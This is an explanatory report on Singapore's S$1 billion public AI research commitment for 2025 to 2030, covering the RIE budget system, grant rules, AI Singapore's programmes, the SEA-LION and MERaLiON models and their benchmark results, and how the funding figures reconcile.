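# Singapore's S$1 billion commitment to public AI research, 2025 to 2030

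## How Singapore funds public research

On 24 January 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced that the government would spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research between 2025 and 2030. The money pays for the National AI Research and Development (NAIRD) Plan, which covers fundamental research, applied research and the training of researchers. The Star reported in *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026) that the money comes from two much larger budgets, the Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plans known as RIE2025 and RIE2030.

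Public research here means government-funded research, done mostly by universities and state institutes. The government funds it through the RIE plans, whose rules determine who may receive a share of the S$1 billion for AI and how soon.

### Five-year budgets since 1991

Singapore has planned its research spending in five-year blocks since 1991, when the government set up a National Science and Technology Board and launched a National Technology Plan. It meant to move the economy into more advanced industries by building up a base of scientists and engineers. In 2010 it widened the plans to include "innovation and enterprise", according to the National Research Foundation's *RIE Ecosystem*, so the budget was also meant to help research results reach the market. The National Research Foundation (NRF) is the department in the Prime Minister's Office that sets research policy. The budgets below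 come from the government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*, which the NRF released in August 2026.

| Plan | Years | Budget (S$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| National Technology Plan 1995 | 1991–1995 | 2 |
| Science & Technology Plan 2000 | 1996–2000 | 4 |
| Science & Technology Plan 2005 | 2001–2005 | 6 |
| Science & Technology Plan 2010 | 2006–2010 | 13.5 |
| RIE2015 | 2011–2015 | 16 |
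| RIE2020 | 2016–2020 | 19 |
| RIE2025 | 2021–2025 | 28 |
| RIE2030 | 2026–2030 | 37 |

The recent plans follow financial years, which begin in April. RIE2025 ran from April 2021 to March 2026 and RIE2030 runs from April 2026 to March 2031, so an AI programme dated "2025 to 2030" overlaps both.

The budgets have grown more than eighteenfold, but these figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the economy grew as well. Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong put RIE2030 at about 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) and said the government had kept to that level for nearly 20 years (*SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Press Conference* (2025)). The 32% rise from RIE2025 to RIE2030 therefore mostly reflects a larger economy rather than a larger share for research. The jump from S$6 billion to S$13.5 billion, which came with the 2006–2010 plan, is harder to explain by economic growth alone. The government founded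 the NRF in that plan's first year.

RIE2030 averages S$7.4 billion a year in state funding, excluding private spending. Companies in Singapore spent S$9.0 billion on research and development in 2023, or S$1.87 for every dollar of public research spending, according to the Singapore government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*. Five years earlier, they spent S$1.48 for every public dollar.

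### How a dollar reaches a laboratory

The RIE Council, which Lee chairs, must endorse a plan. Its members are ministers and outside scientists and executives, and the NRF's list includes Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the chief executives of Intel and Siemens. The Council advises the government and does not run programmes. It endorsed RIE2030 on 5 December 2025, and Lee announced the S$37 billion the same day, as the NRF reported in *Singapore unveils S$37 billion RIE2030 Plan to advance research and innovation* (2025).

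The NRF then allocates the money to Domains and Horizontals. Domains are sectors, each led by one or two ministries. Under RIE2025, the trade and transport ministries led Manufacturing, Trade and Connectivity; the health and education ministries led Human Health and Potential; and the environment and national development ministries led Urban Solutions and Sustainability. Teo's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) leads the fourth Domain, Smart Nation and Digital Economy (SNDE). SNDE holds the dedicated AI funding and also covers quantum technology and digital trust. MDDI drew up the NAIRD Plan with the NRF.

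Horizontals are functions that every sector needs. RIE2025 had three: Academic Research, Manpower, and Innovation and Enterprise. RIE2030 keeps the first two, with Manpower renamed Talent, and moves Innovation and Enterprise into the Domains. Lee argued that each sector could then plan its whole path from research to product.

The government initially allocated about S$31 billion to RIE2030. Of this, S$10.8 billion went to mission-oriented research in the Domains, with health receiving the most at S$4.7 billion and SNDE the least at S$1.2 billion. Another S$8.9 billion supports the core capabilities of universities and state research institutes, S$7.5 billion goes to innovation and enterprise, and S$3.5 billion goes to developing talent. AI projects are also funded through the health Domain and universities' core funding, so any single figure for "AI research" depends partly on how the term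 is defined.

Agencies turn allocations into programmes, which the government calls funding initiatives. The Auditor-General's Office (AGO) examined eleven of them in an audit of RIE2025 grants in 2024/25. It found that each initiative it checked had an approval paper setting out the objectives, expected results and review arrangements. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), with S$8.24 billion, and the NRF, with S$5.68 billion, together managed about half of the RIE2025 budget.

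Researchers then compete for grants. The agency opens a call for proposals, expert reviewers (some from abroad) assess the submissions, and the successful teams receive a letter of award. The money goes to a host institution, the university or institute that employs the researchers.

The rules of AI Singapore, the national AI programme founded in 2017, show the last steps most clearly. The National University of Singapore (NUS) hosts the programme. When AI Singapore (2020) issued its research grant terms, its funders were the NRF and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Under those terms, a project's host institution claimed money every six months. With each claim it sent a schedule of its spending, certified by its chief financial officer, and a report on the performance targets in the award. AI Singapore paid the claim once it had received the money from its own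 funders. The host institution passed on the shares of any partner institutions and had four months after the project ended to return unspent money. The money could not fund research overseas unless the contract expressly allowed it.

Guidelines that AI Singapore (2020) put into effect that November also limited what a grant could pay for. A grant covered research staff, equipment, travel and postgraduate scholarships. It did not cover patent applications, office rent, substitutes to teach the lead investigators' classes, or the lead investigators' salaries, which the university therefore continued to pay.

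Grants also include a sum on top of these direct costs for indirect costs, such as laboratory space, utilities and administration. AGO gives the RIE2025 rate as 30% of direct costs, up from 20% under RIE2020. At that rate, a project with S$1 million of direct costs receives S$1.3 million, and about 23 cents of each dollar awarded covers the institution's overheads.

### A small circle of institutions

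A few organisations have more than one role in this funding route. A*STAR, which the government set up in 2001, runs public research institutes outside the universities and also awards grants to other institutions. Its divisions used to both award and receive grants. After an earlier audit in 2017/18, it moved competitive grants into a separate office, which AGO counted as good practice. NUS does a large amount of research and also distributes research money through AI Singapore, which the 2020 grant terms define as NUS acting through a programme office. NUS and the other big research university, Nanyang Technological University (NTU), became self-governing corporations in 2006.

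Conflicts of interest are a constant risk in such a small system, and the audit found some. Declarations of interest from several NRF reviewers were missing or incomplete, and six institute directors had endorsed progress reports on projects they led. The sums involved in accounting errors were small (A*STAR and the auditors traced about S$420,000 in salaries charged to the wrong projects), and AGO judged the controls at both agencies to be generally sound. AGO was checking procedure, and its remit did not include judging whether the research was worth funding.

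In 2024, opposition member of Parliament He Ting Ru asked why Singapore had not copied the Advanced Research Projects Agencies (ARPA) of the United States, where expert programme managers choose research directions and fund them on their own authority. The Prime Minister's Office replied in *Data on Research Grants Administered Directly by National Research Foundation* (2024) that such agencies depend on a strong cadre of programme managers, and that the government would use the model where it suited Singapore. RIE2030 moves partly in that direction with MISSION, a new health research scheme in which programme directors steer the projects and funding depends on milestones.

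### Why a budget is not yet spending

The government intends to commit the S$37 billion over five years, as it develops programmes and as needs arise. Even after it has set up a programme, it pays out the money slowly. By the end of June 2024, more than three years into RIE2025, agencies had awarded S$2.16 billion of the S$4.15 billion budgeted for the eleven initiatives in the audit, and had paid out S$0.65 billion, or 16% of the budget. The NRF's scheme for research talent had paid out a smaller share of its budget, S$22.1 million of S$366.5 million, although it had awarded S$217.7 million.

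These figures do not by themselves point to a failure. Agencies have to call for proposals and review them, the winning teams have to recruit, and many institutions claim money only after spending it. A four-year project that starts in the third year of a plan will still be drawing on its grant after the plan has ended. The Singapore government expects the AI programmes it funded under RIE2025 to continue spending during RIE2030. "S$1 billion for AI research" can therefore be an accurate description of Singapore's budget when laboratories have received only a fraction of the money. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that it generally does not disclose precise allocations, so outsiders will find it hard to determine how large that fraction is.

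The government also keeps part of each plan's budget unallocated for unforeseen needs and opportunities, and calls this reserve White Space. RIE2030 started with S$5 billion of White Space and S$1 billion for research infrastructure, which together account for the difference between the S$31 billion allocated and the S$37 billion announced.

RIE2025 shows how far the reserve can shift a plan. It opened with S$25 billion, of which S$3.7 billion was White Space. In 2024 the government added S$3 billion, and by the end it had used the whole reserve, partly to raise spending on AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. It also moved money between programmes after a mid-term review. SNDE, the Domain that contains AI, began with S$0.6 billion and ended with about S$2 billion. Its S$1.2 billion allocation under RIE2030 may also change substantially.

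### Research and adoption

Singapore funds fundamental and applied AI research, and it helps organisations adopt AI that already works. Press reports often mix up these three kinds of support.

Fundamental research is the search for new methods or explanations without a particular customer in mind. One example is research into AI that needs less energy and water. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, Teo (2026) described looking for savings at every level, from chip architecture to the design of models and applications. Teo wanted the new research centres to share their discoveries openly, which would let foreign laboratories and companies use them as freely as Singaporean ones.

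Applied research starts with a practical use. A*STAR's AI centre for manufacturing works with multinationals and local companies on problems that a whole industry shares, such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance. Researchers still have to find out whether a method works on real factory data and, if it doesn't, what has to change. One RIE2025 scheme paid public researchers to develop technology ahead of industrial demand, and the Singapore government concedes that its results were mixed: companies struggled to see what they would gain, and the researchers often gave too little weight to commercial needs. New schemes built around problems that industry has helped to define will replace it.

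Adoption means using AI in an organisation's work. Changi Airport uses it in security screening and baggage handling, and leading companies have set up more than 60 of their own AI centres to apply it to everyday business problems. The obstacles to adoption have more to do with staff, data and cost than with open scientific questions.

People Matters, in *Singapore commits S$1 billion to AI research*, reported that the new money would help speed up adoption in manufacturing, trade, healthcare, urban solutions and sustainability, and gave the airport as the example. That list closely matches the names of three RIE Domains, which are headings for research spending. The government had already blurred research and adoption. Teo brought up the airport while introducing applied research, and MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) describes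 the applied part of the plan as building capabilities "to support the adoption and application of AI". The airport did applied research when it developed some of its tools with A*STAR and university partners, and its daily use of those tools is adoption.

The distinction matters most when deciding how long to wait before judging the spending. A company that installs a working system may know within months whether it helps, but research can take much longer to show results. Singapore has invested in quantum science since 2007, and in 2026 Lee wrote in the foreword to the RIE2025 report that the field's practical possibilities were only then becoming visible.

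## 2017 to 2025: the first national AI research programmes

Singapore began its national programme for AI research in 2017, ten years after it began investing in quantum science. In May of that year the NRF announced AI Singapore and promised it up to S$150 million over five years. The founding press release, *AI.SG* (2017), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), set three objectives. AI Singapore was to apply AI to large public problems, such as rush-hour traffic and care for an ageing population; invest in long-range research, for example on AI that can explain its decisions; and spread AI through industry by delivering 100 projects and proofs of concept.

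Skilled people were scarce, and most Singapore companies could not afford their own AI programme or assemble the mix of specialists needed to build one, so the government decided to pool that expertise through the industry projects. AI Singapore's budget has therefore paid for both research and adoption from the start, and any total for "AI research" that includes this budget also includes spending on adoption.

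### From S$150 million to "over S$500 million"

The government published its first National AI Strategy in 2019. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) describes it as a strategy of flagship projects. By 2021, several of these projects were in use, according to Smart Nation, the government's digital programme. They included SELENA+, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and a chatbot that passes residents' complaints about their neighbourhood to the right agency.

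The 2021 update also added S$180 million for AI under RIE2025, to cover fundamental research, turning research results into products, and joint projects with industry. In 2022 the government announced a further US$50 million (about S$70 million at the time) for AI manpower. In December 2023 it published a second strategy, NAIS 2.0, which it updated in May 2026. Forbes and colleagues see NAIS 2.0 as a move from separate pilot projects towards AI throughout the economy and society. The NAIRD Plan is the research part of that strategy.

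Officials put research funding in this period at "over S$500 million". According to *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, a Straits Times report on the website of JTC, a state agency, the money covered 2019 to 2023 and came from RIE2020 and RIE2025, and the new S$1 billion is the second tranche. Teo gave a similar figure in June 2023, about S$500 million over the previous five years, according to EDB's *About S$500 million invested in AI innovation in last 5 years*. According to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, the whole sum went through AI Singapore.

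The announced sums come to less than that. AI Singapore's first S$150 million and the S$180 million added in 2021 make S$330 million. The 2022 manpower money brings the total to about S$400 million, if it was not part of the S$180 million. Even this total is too high, because it includes whatever AI Singapore spent in 2017 and 2018 and all of the S$180 million, although RIE2025 ran until March 2026. The announcements therefore leave at least S$100 million unexplained, and probably a good deal more.

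Language models probably account for little of the gap, since Teo was already using the figure five months before AI Singapore released its first model. AI projects in universities, A*STAR institutes and the health Domain are more likely to explain it, in which case The Nation's attribution to AI Singapore is wrong. Officials have not published a list of projects or made clear whether the S$500 million is the amount awarded or the amount paid out.

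Official totals for AI spending depend heavily on the definition used. The Singapore government also estimates that about S$2 billion, or 7% of the RIE2025 budget, went to initiatives explicitly linked to AI in all Domains and Horizontals. (SNDE's final budget was also about S$2 billion, but it includes quantum technology and excludes AI work in other Domains.) The AI total covers the whole of RIE2025, so it overlaps the "over S$500 million" period for less than three years. Either spending on AI rose steeply after 2023 or the government counted far more kinds of project the second time. Both are plausible, because the S$2 billion includes the first money for the NAIRD Plan and for the AI for Science initiative of 2024.

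### What AI Singapore did with its share

AI Singapore's best-known scheme, 100 Experiments (100E), builds models for problems that companies bring to it. The company and AI Singapore share the cost of each project. AI Singapore's engineers and apprentices do most of the building, and the company receives the model.

The insurer Sompo joined in 2019 to catch more fraudulent claims. Within seven months it had a machine-learning model that raised detection rates by 90%, and it expected to save S$200,000 to S$300,000 a year after three years. A project with IBM automated the sorting of products by risk level, which cut the work from a week to an hour with over 90% accuracy. Both examples are success stories chosen by two officials whose teams oversee the research plan, in their article *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (Ethos, 2025).

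The apprentices come from the AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP), which AI Singapore has run since 2018. It gives nine months of practical training in machine learning and data science. Apprentices work on real projects for companies or for AI Singapore, under its full-time engineers, and are free to go elsewhere afterwards. 100E relies on AIAP for much of its labour and provides the projects on which apprentices train.

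When AI Singapore changed chairmen in July 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) credited the programme with over 300 AI projects and close to 500 Singaporean engineers (MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026)), though other published counts differ.

| Published | Source | People trained | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Smart Nation | about 180 AI engineers | over 70 companies supported |
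| February 2026 | MDDI, to Parliament | over 400 practitioners | – |
| July 2026 | MDDI | close to 500 Singaporean engineers | over 300, all of AI Singapore |
| August 2026 | Singapore government | over 500 practitioners | close to 300, 100E only |
| 2026 | Forbes and colleagues | more than 600 graduates | – |

Most of these figures are consistent. "Over 400" and "close to 500" can describe the same group, and the August figure may be higher because it is not limited to Singaporeans. The project counts differ because one covers everything AI Singapore has delivered and the other covers a single scheme. The figure of 600, which Forbes and colleagues take from a 2024 AI Singapore web page, is harder to reconcile because the official counts two years later are lower. It may include people who were still in training or who took other courses, so the official count of roughly 500 is safer to use.

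AI Singapore planned to deliver 100 projects in five years and has delivered about 300 in nine. The totals do not separate models that companies still use from prototypes they dropped.

AI Singapore also funds research, in amounts that are easier to trace. In July 2023, it awarded up to S$20 million to five teams working on robust AI and the discovery of new materials, in collaboration with the defence ministry and its research laboratories (AI Singapore, 2023). It has supported more than 60 doctoral students through its PhD Fellowships. It also advertised an NRF Investigatorship in AI, worth S$3.25 million over five years, for established researchers to do high-risk work.

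### SEA-LION: adapting other people's models

AI Singapore's most visible research product is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of large language models that anyone can download. AI Singapore released the first model in November 2023. The S$70 million National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme funds both SEA-LION and A*STAR's speech models, MERaLiON. Senior Minister of State Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that the programme was also meant to build research skills and develop AI talent.

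AI Singapore trained the early SEA-LION models from scratch, according to Stanford CRFM's *ThaiExam Leaderboard in HELM* (2024). For the third version, described in *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), it took finished models released by Meta and Google and trained them further on regional languages. Later versions have used models from Alibaba and Nvidia. This is far cheaper, because the company that made the base model has already paid for most of the training. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the SEA-LION version based on it added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, or about 0.3% more.

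AI Singapore has not committed itself to one supplier of base models. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the Qwen-based version of SEA-LION as a change of supplier, but *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) lists SEA-LION models of the same generation that start from Google's Gemma. AI Singapore released another Qwen version, 4.5, in May 2026, and version 4.8, which starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3, in September 2026.

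AI Singapore describes how it made version 4.8 in a technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The two models have 30 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller uses only 3 billion of its parameters for any one token and the larger only 12 billion, which reduces the computation needed to run them. AI Singapore adapted the models in three steps.

The first is continued pre-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but from a new mixture of text. AI Singapore used little ordinary web text. It gave the most weight to instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, and added sentences paired with their translations, both from English into regional languages and from those languages into English. It also included mathematics, science and computer code so that the model would keep its existing skills.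 Training the smaller model on 150 billion tokens took 114 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. Training the larger one on 33.5 billion tokens took 187 hours on the same number of chips.

The second step is on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a bigger "teacher". The student writes its own answer to a prompt. The teacher, here Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, then assigns probabilities to the tokens that could have come at each position in that answer. Training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities $p$ and the teacher's probabilities $q$, which AI Singapore measures with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

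$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

$v$ runs over the possible next tokens, though in practice AI Singapore uses only the teacher's top candidates. The value is zero when the two models' probabilities match, and large when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. Because the student generates the answers, training corrects mistakes that the student actually makes. During the same run, AI Singapore also trains the student on prepared example answers in eight regional languages and English.

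In the last step AI Singapore merges the result with Nvidia's own finished model of the same size, combining the parameters of the two.

One weakness remains after all three steps. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model reads. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Tamil document therefore takes up that much more of the model's working space, and a given number of training tokens contains much less Tamil. AI Singapore had once chosen a base model partly to avoid this problem. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* gives Gemma's better tokenizer as one reason for its use in SEA-LION version 3.

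### How much the adaptation improves the models

AI Singapore tests its models on SEA-HELM, a benchmark it built with native speakers. SEA-HELM covers seven languages and includes tests of grammar, reasoning, cultural knowledge and the ability to recognise unsafe requests. AI Singapore averages each model's scores over eight runs and adjusts them for what a model could get by guessing. In September 2026, the larger model compared with its Nvidia base as follows:

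| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 34.5 |
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 26.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 15.1 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 12.1 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 4.6 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 4.1 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 | 14.1 |

Tamil and Burmese account for about 60% of the total gain. Part of the improvement in Thai and Vietnamese may come from fixing an odd weakness in the base model, Nemotron 3 Super, since Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano scores higher in both languages. Filipino improved although the continued pre-training included no Filipino text. AI Singapore attributes this to skills carried over from other languages, but the example answers it used in the second step included Filipino.

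The smaller model's average score improved much less, from 46.9 to 51.6, and its Thai score was 0.3 points lower than Nemotron 3 Nano's. Its Burmese score remains very poor, at 10.6.

The larger model got much better at recognising unsafe requests in Tamil but somewhat worse in Indonesian and Filipino. The smaller model's safety score was zero in both Tamil and Burmese. AI Singapore's model card for version 4.5, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever uses it, so a company that wants to offer it to customers has to budget for the work.

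### MERaLiON: speech

A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research builds MERaLiON, which addresses the same problem in speech. Speech recognition trained elsewhere can fail when Singaporeans switch between languages or speak English with local vocabulary and accents. In December 2024 the institute published two models. *MERaLiON-AudioLLM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that takes in both speech and text, and describes it as the first designed for Singapore's mix of languages. *MERaLiON-SpeechEncoder* (Huzaifah, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a component that turns sound into a form other speech systems can use.

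Unlike the recent SEA-LION models, the speech encoder was trained from scratch. Huzaifah and colleagues used 200,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, hiding parts of the signal and having the model predict what was missing. It did better on spontaneous and Singaporean speech and was competitive with leading encoders on ten other tasks. At release, it supported mainly English.

A later model, *MERaLiON-SER* (2025), recognises emotion in a speaker's voice, and A*STAR compared it with commercial systems. A*STAR scored the models by unweighted average recall, the share of examples a model gets right for each emotion, averaged over the emotions so that common ones don't count for more. MERaLiON-SER scored 53.9% on two-second clips with seven emotions, where guessing would give about 14%, and 70.0% on longer clips with four emotions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored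 lower on average, although they came closer on the longer clips.

The result is better evidence for specialised training than for regional training. A*STAR's own general audio model, MERaLiON-2, also scored lower, at 43% to 60%. The closest competitor was emotion2vec, another model specialised for emotion, which trailed by 2 to 7 points except in Malay, where it did slightly better.

### Are general models good enough?

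An obvious objection to this spending is that the big AI companies improve their models across languages every few months. If commercial models already handle Indonesian or Thai well, a S$70 million regional programme provides only a short-lived advantage.

Singapore's officials concede part of this. Tan said that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" and described it as a base model that understands the region. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told GovInsider that SEA-LION would not solve everything on its own and could become part of a system that also uses global models (*What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*).

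The SEA-HELM scores mostly support the objection for the region's larger languages. Nvidia's Nemotron scored between 67 and 71 in Indonesian, Malay and Filipino before AI Singapore adapted it, and adaptation added less than five points. In Tamil and Burmese, the unadapted model was close to useless. But Nemotron is a weak baseline for these two languages because its tokenizer suits them poorly, and a general model with a better tokenizer might need much less adaptation.

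AI Singapore trained version 4.5 of SEA-LION using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as a teacher, and version 4.8 using Nemotron 3 Ultra. This makes sense only if the teacher is better than the model being trained, so an organisation that can run these large general models has less to gain from SEA-LION.

The leaderboard results don't resolve the objection either. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* reports that the Qwen version ranked first on SEA-HELM in November 2025, but only among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. That category excludes the largest open models and all the closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI Singapore also wrote the test. The technical report on version 4.8 compares the new models only with Nvidia's.

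The case for SEA-LION is therefore narrower but still reasonable. A hospital or ministry can run it on its own machines, keep its data there and adapt the model further, using a fraction of the computing power the teacher model needs. Performance in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, improves a great deal. AI Singapore says it has also released more than 1 trillion tokens of regional text (AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*), along with its benchmarks. Makers of general models can use both, so the text and benchmarks could remain valuable even if those models overtake SEA-LION.

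There is little evidence of SEA-LION's use. The Indonesian technology group GoTo has adopted it, according to The Nation, and AI Singapore has run a regional contest for developers, but these facts don't show how many people depend on the model or whether it serves them better than alternatives would.

### Evaluations of the earlier spending

The NRF commissioned or published three assessments relevant to this period, if one counts a parliamentary answer by MDDI about NRF schemes. None was designed to measure the results of the S$500 million.

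The NRF's 2021–2022 study of Singapore's foundational AI research helped officials choose which areas to concentrate on. According to Ethos, the resulting priorities were responsible AI, resource-efficient AI and reasoning AI. The first two reappear by name in the NAIRD Plan.

The evidence on research quality comes mainly from citations. Field-weighted citation impact compares how often other researchers cite a country's papers with the average for similar papers. Singapore ranked first in the world for AI on this measure for 2018 to 2021, and first or second for 2020 to 2025. These results are excellent, but they give little support to the government's statement in the RIE2025 report of August 2026 that AI research had "strengthened significantly". Singapore was already at the top when RIE2025 began, so its ranking could not improve. The measure is also an average, so a small country can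 lead with a modest number of strong papers.

The RIE2025 report gives more detail on SELENA+, the eye-screening system. In 2021 the government projected that it would screen 120,000 patients a year. The national programme that uses it now screens 120,000 to 200,000 people a year at 23 clinics, and most reports are ready within an hour. The system has not yet saved labour, because people still review every report. The government expects to halve their reading workload once the system can clear healthy patients by itself.

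Another of the report's AI examples is weaker. The engineering company Mencast Marine and A*STAR made a ship's propeller entirely by 3D printing, which cut production time by nearly half. They also used AI to speed up the design, but the government describes that part as still maturing, so the time saved is mostly due to 3D printing.

There is some evidence that AI health research has had an effect. AI Singapore's 2018 Grand Challenge on health led to EMPOWER+, an app for people with diabetes and related conditions. Officials write in Ethos that initial studies found better blood sugar control. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2024 trial with more than 80,000 participants in which AI-driven prompts raised physical activity by more than 6%, but do not link the trial to AI Singapore's funding.

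In February 2026, He Ting Ru asked whether the government judged that the manpower initiatives announced in 2022, including the US$50 million, had met their objectives, and on what basis. MDDI (2026) replied in writing that the money had expanded AIAP and created a new NRF Fellowship for AI. It reported over 400 trained practitioners and said that over 85% of graduates had taken AI engineering-related roles across the economy, while the rest had joined AI Singapore.

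The employment figure is good, and it is the closest thing to an outcome in the ministry's answer. It would be more informative alongside the careers of similar applicants who did not get a place, some of whom presumably found AI jobs anyway, but the ministry gave no such comparison. It also did not say whether the objectives had been met. Four researchers had received the new fellowships. They were still early in their work, and the NRF planned to follow their progress.

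## January 2026: what was announced and how much money it is

Teo announced the S$1 billion at a gala dinner for Singapore AI Research Week, while one of the field's main academic conferences was meeting in the city. The government will spend the money on fundamental AI, applied AI and talent.

For fundamental AI, it will set up research centres of excellence (RCEs) in public research institutions, with four priorities that The Straits Times explained in its report on the JTC website. Resource-efficient AI needs less computing power and data. Responsible AI resists misuse, such as attempts to make it produce harmful content. "Emerging AI methodologies" are new ways of building AI, including models that act autonomously or handle several types of data. "General-purpose AI" can do many tasks across different fields, so one system could both read research papers and analyse proteins. The last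 two priorities overlap a great deal, since the leading commercial models of 2026 fit both descriptions.

For applied AI, the plan funds research that helps industry and the RIE Domains use AI. The government also aims to train researchers it calls "bilingual", who know both AI and another field, and engineers who can turn theory into working systems. The funding for talent covers every stage from school pupils to professors.

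Teo made her fullest argument for resource-efficient AI. Training and running AI models takes large amounts of energy and water. Singapore is making room for up to 50% more data centre capacity but has also committed to net-zero emissions by 2050. Teo compared the problem to the country's water shortage, which decades of research helped ease, partly through NEWater, a supply made from wastewater. Singaporean companies now sell water technology abroad, and she hoped efficient AI would likewise help other places with similar constraints.

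Teo gave much less justification for the other priorities. In her speech, she called responsible AI a fundamental challenge and mentioned discussing it with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio two days earlier, but she did not argue for the research in detail. She did not mention general-purpose AI, which MDDI listed in the press release without explaining what a small public programme could add to a field where the largest companies already compete.

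The NAIRD Plan existed before that evening, although press reports described Teo as launching it. Teo called it the "updated" plan, and the Singapore government confirmed in August 2026 that RIE2025 had already funded it.

### What the government left out

MDDI's release refers to an Annex A for more detail on the three areas, but the text of the release does not include the annex. Neither the main text nor Teo's speech gives a split of the money between the areas, a yearly budget, the number of centres or any numerical targets.

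The annex probably doesn't give the split between the three areas either. A month later, He Ting Ru asked in Parliament how the government would divide the money, and on what principles. MDDI could have pointed to the annex if the answer were there, but it declined to disclose precise allocations, so that it could respond to new opportunities. It named three broad aims: sustaining long-term investment, creating value in high-impact areas, and keeping Singapore's research and talent competitive.

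Flexibility is a good reason not to fix the allocations for five years, but a weaker reason to keep the starting figures private. The government published starting allocations for every Domain in RIE2030 and noted that the overall budget could change as priorities shifted. It could do the same for the NAIRD Plan.

Teo asked what success would look like and described it as a "vibrant, diverse yet close-knit research ecosystem". As evidence, Teo cited 40 events during the research week and more than 4,000 participants over the previous year at Lorong AI, a meeting place for people who work on AI. These figures show interest in AI, but they would be much the same whether the research was good or bad.

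The contents of the NAIRD Plan also changed between January and August. One part of the RIE2030 Plan repeats the January list of fundamental AI, applied AI and talent. Another lists three thrusts: the new centres, the use of AI to speed up research, and the use of AI to transform industries. The second thrust refers to AI for Science, a S$120 million initiative that the NRF announced in October 2024. The government's budget notes, however, list AI for Science separately from the NAIRD Plan, with funding from a different part of RIE2025. If the S$1 billion includes AI for Science, up to 12% of it was announced more than a year before Teo spoke.

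### Which budget pays

Official and press accounts differ on where the money comes from. MDDI called it an "additional investment" over five years, from 2025 to 2030. The Straits Times and EDB, the government's investment promotion agency, name both RIE2025 and RIE2030 as sources. The RIE2030 Plan, published seven months later, describes the NAIRD Plan as "updated in Jan 2026 with over $1 billion committed under RIE2030".

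RIE2030 began in April 2026, so it could not have funded anything before then. If the programme started in 2025, the money for its first year must come from RIE2025, which still had about nine weeks to run when Teo made the announcement.

The budget notes in the RIE2030 Plan also support this, listing the NAIRD Plan among the initiatives that RIE2025 funded through the SNDE Domain. Agencies will still be spending that money during RIE2030, so an official could loosely describe all of it as "under RIE2030".

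The size of the SNDE budget is further evidence. If the whole S$1 billion came out of the Domain's initial S$1.2 billion under RIE2030, less than S$200 million would remain over five years for everything else, including the Centre for Quantum Technologies, five national quantum programmes and a cybersecurity programme with two new branches. That would be very tight, though the government could add money from its reserve or pay for some of the AI work from the separate budgets for talent and universities.

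Most likely, the money comes from both plans and laboratories will spend most of it during RIE2030. The RIE2030 Plan's wording could mean that the S$1 billion is entirely new money, on top of what RIE2025 had already given the NAIRD Plan. That wording deserves some weight because the RIE2030 Plan is the later document and the NRF, which administers the money, published it. But if the money were all new, the programme's stated start in 2025 would be hard to explain.

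How much of the S$1 billion was new money in January 2026 depends on what "additional" means. It most naturally means in addition to the "over S$500 million" of the first period, and The Straits Times called the new sum the second tranche. On that reading, the S$1 billion could include RIE2025 money already set aside before the announcement, but the government has not published how much.

### S$200 million a year

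S$1 billion over five years is S$200 million a year. This is a minimum, because the commitment is for "more than" S$1 billion. If all of it came from RIE2030, it would make up 2.7% of that plan's S$37 billion:

$$\frac{1}{37} \approx 2.7\%$$

If the five years instead run from April 2025 to March 2030, and the government spreads the money evenly, S$200 million comes from RIE2025 and S$800 million from RIE2030. The commitment's share of RIE2030 then falls to 2.2%.

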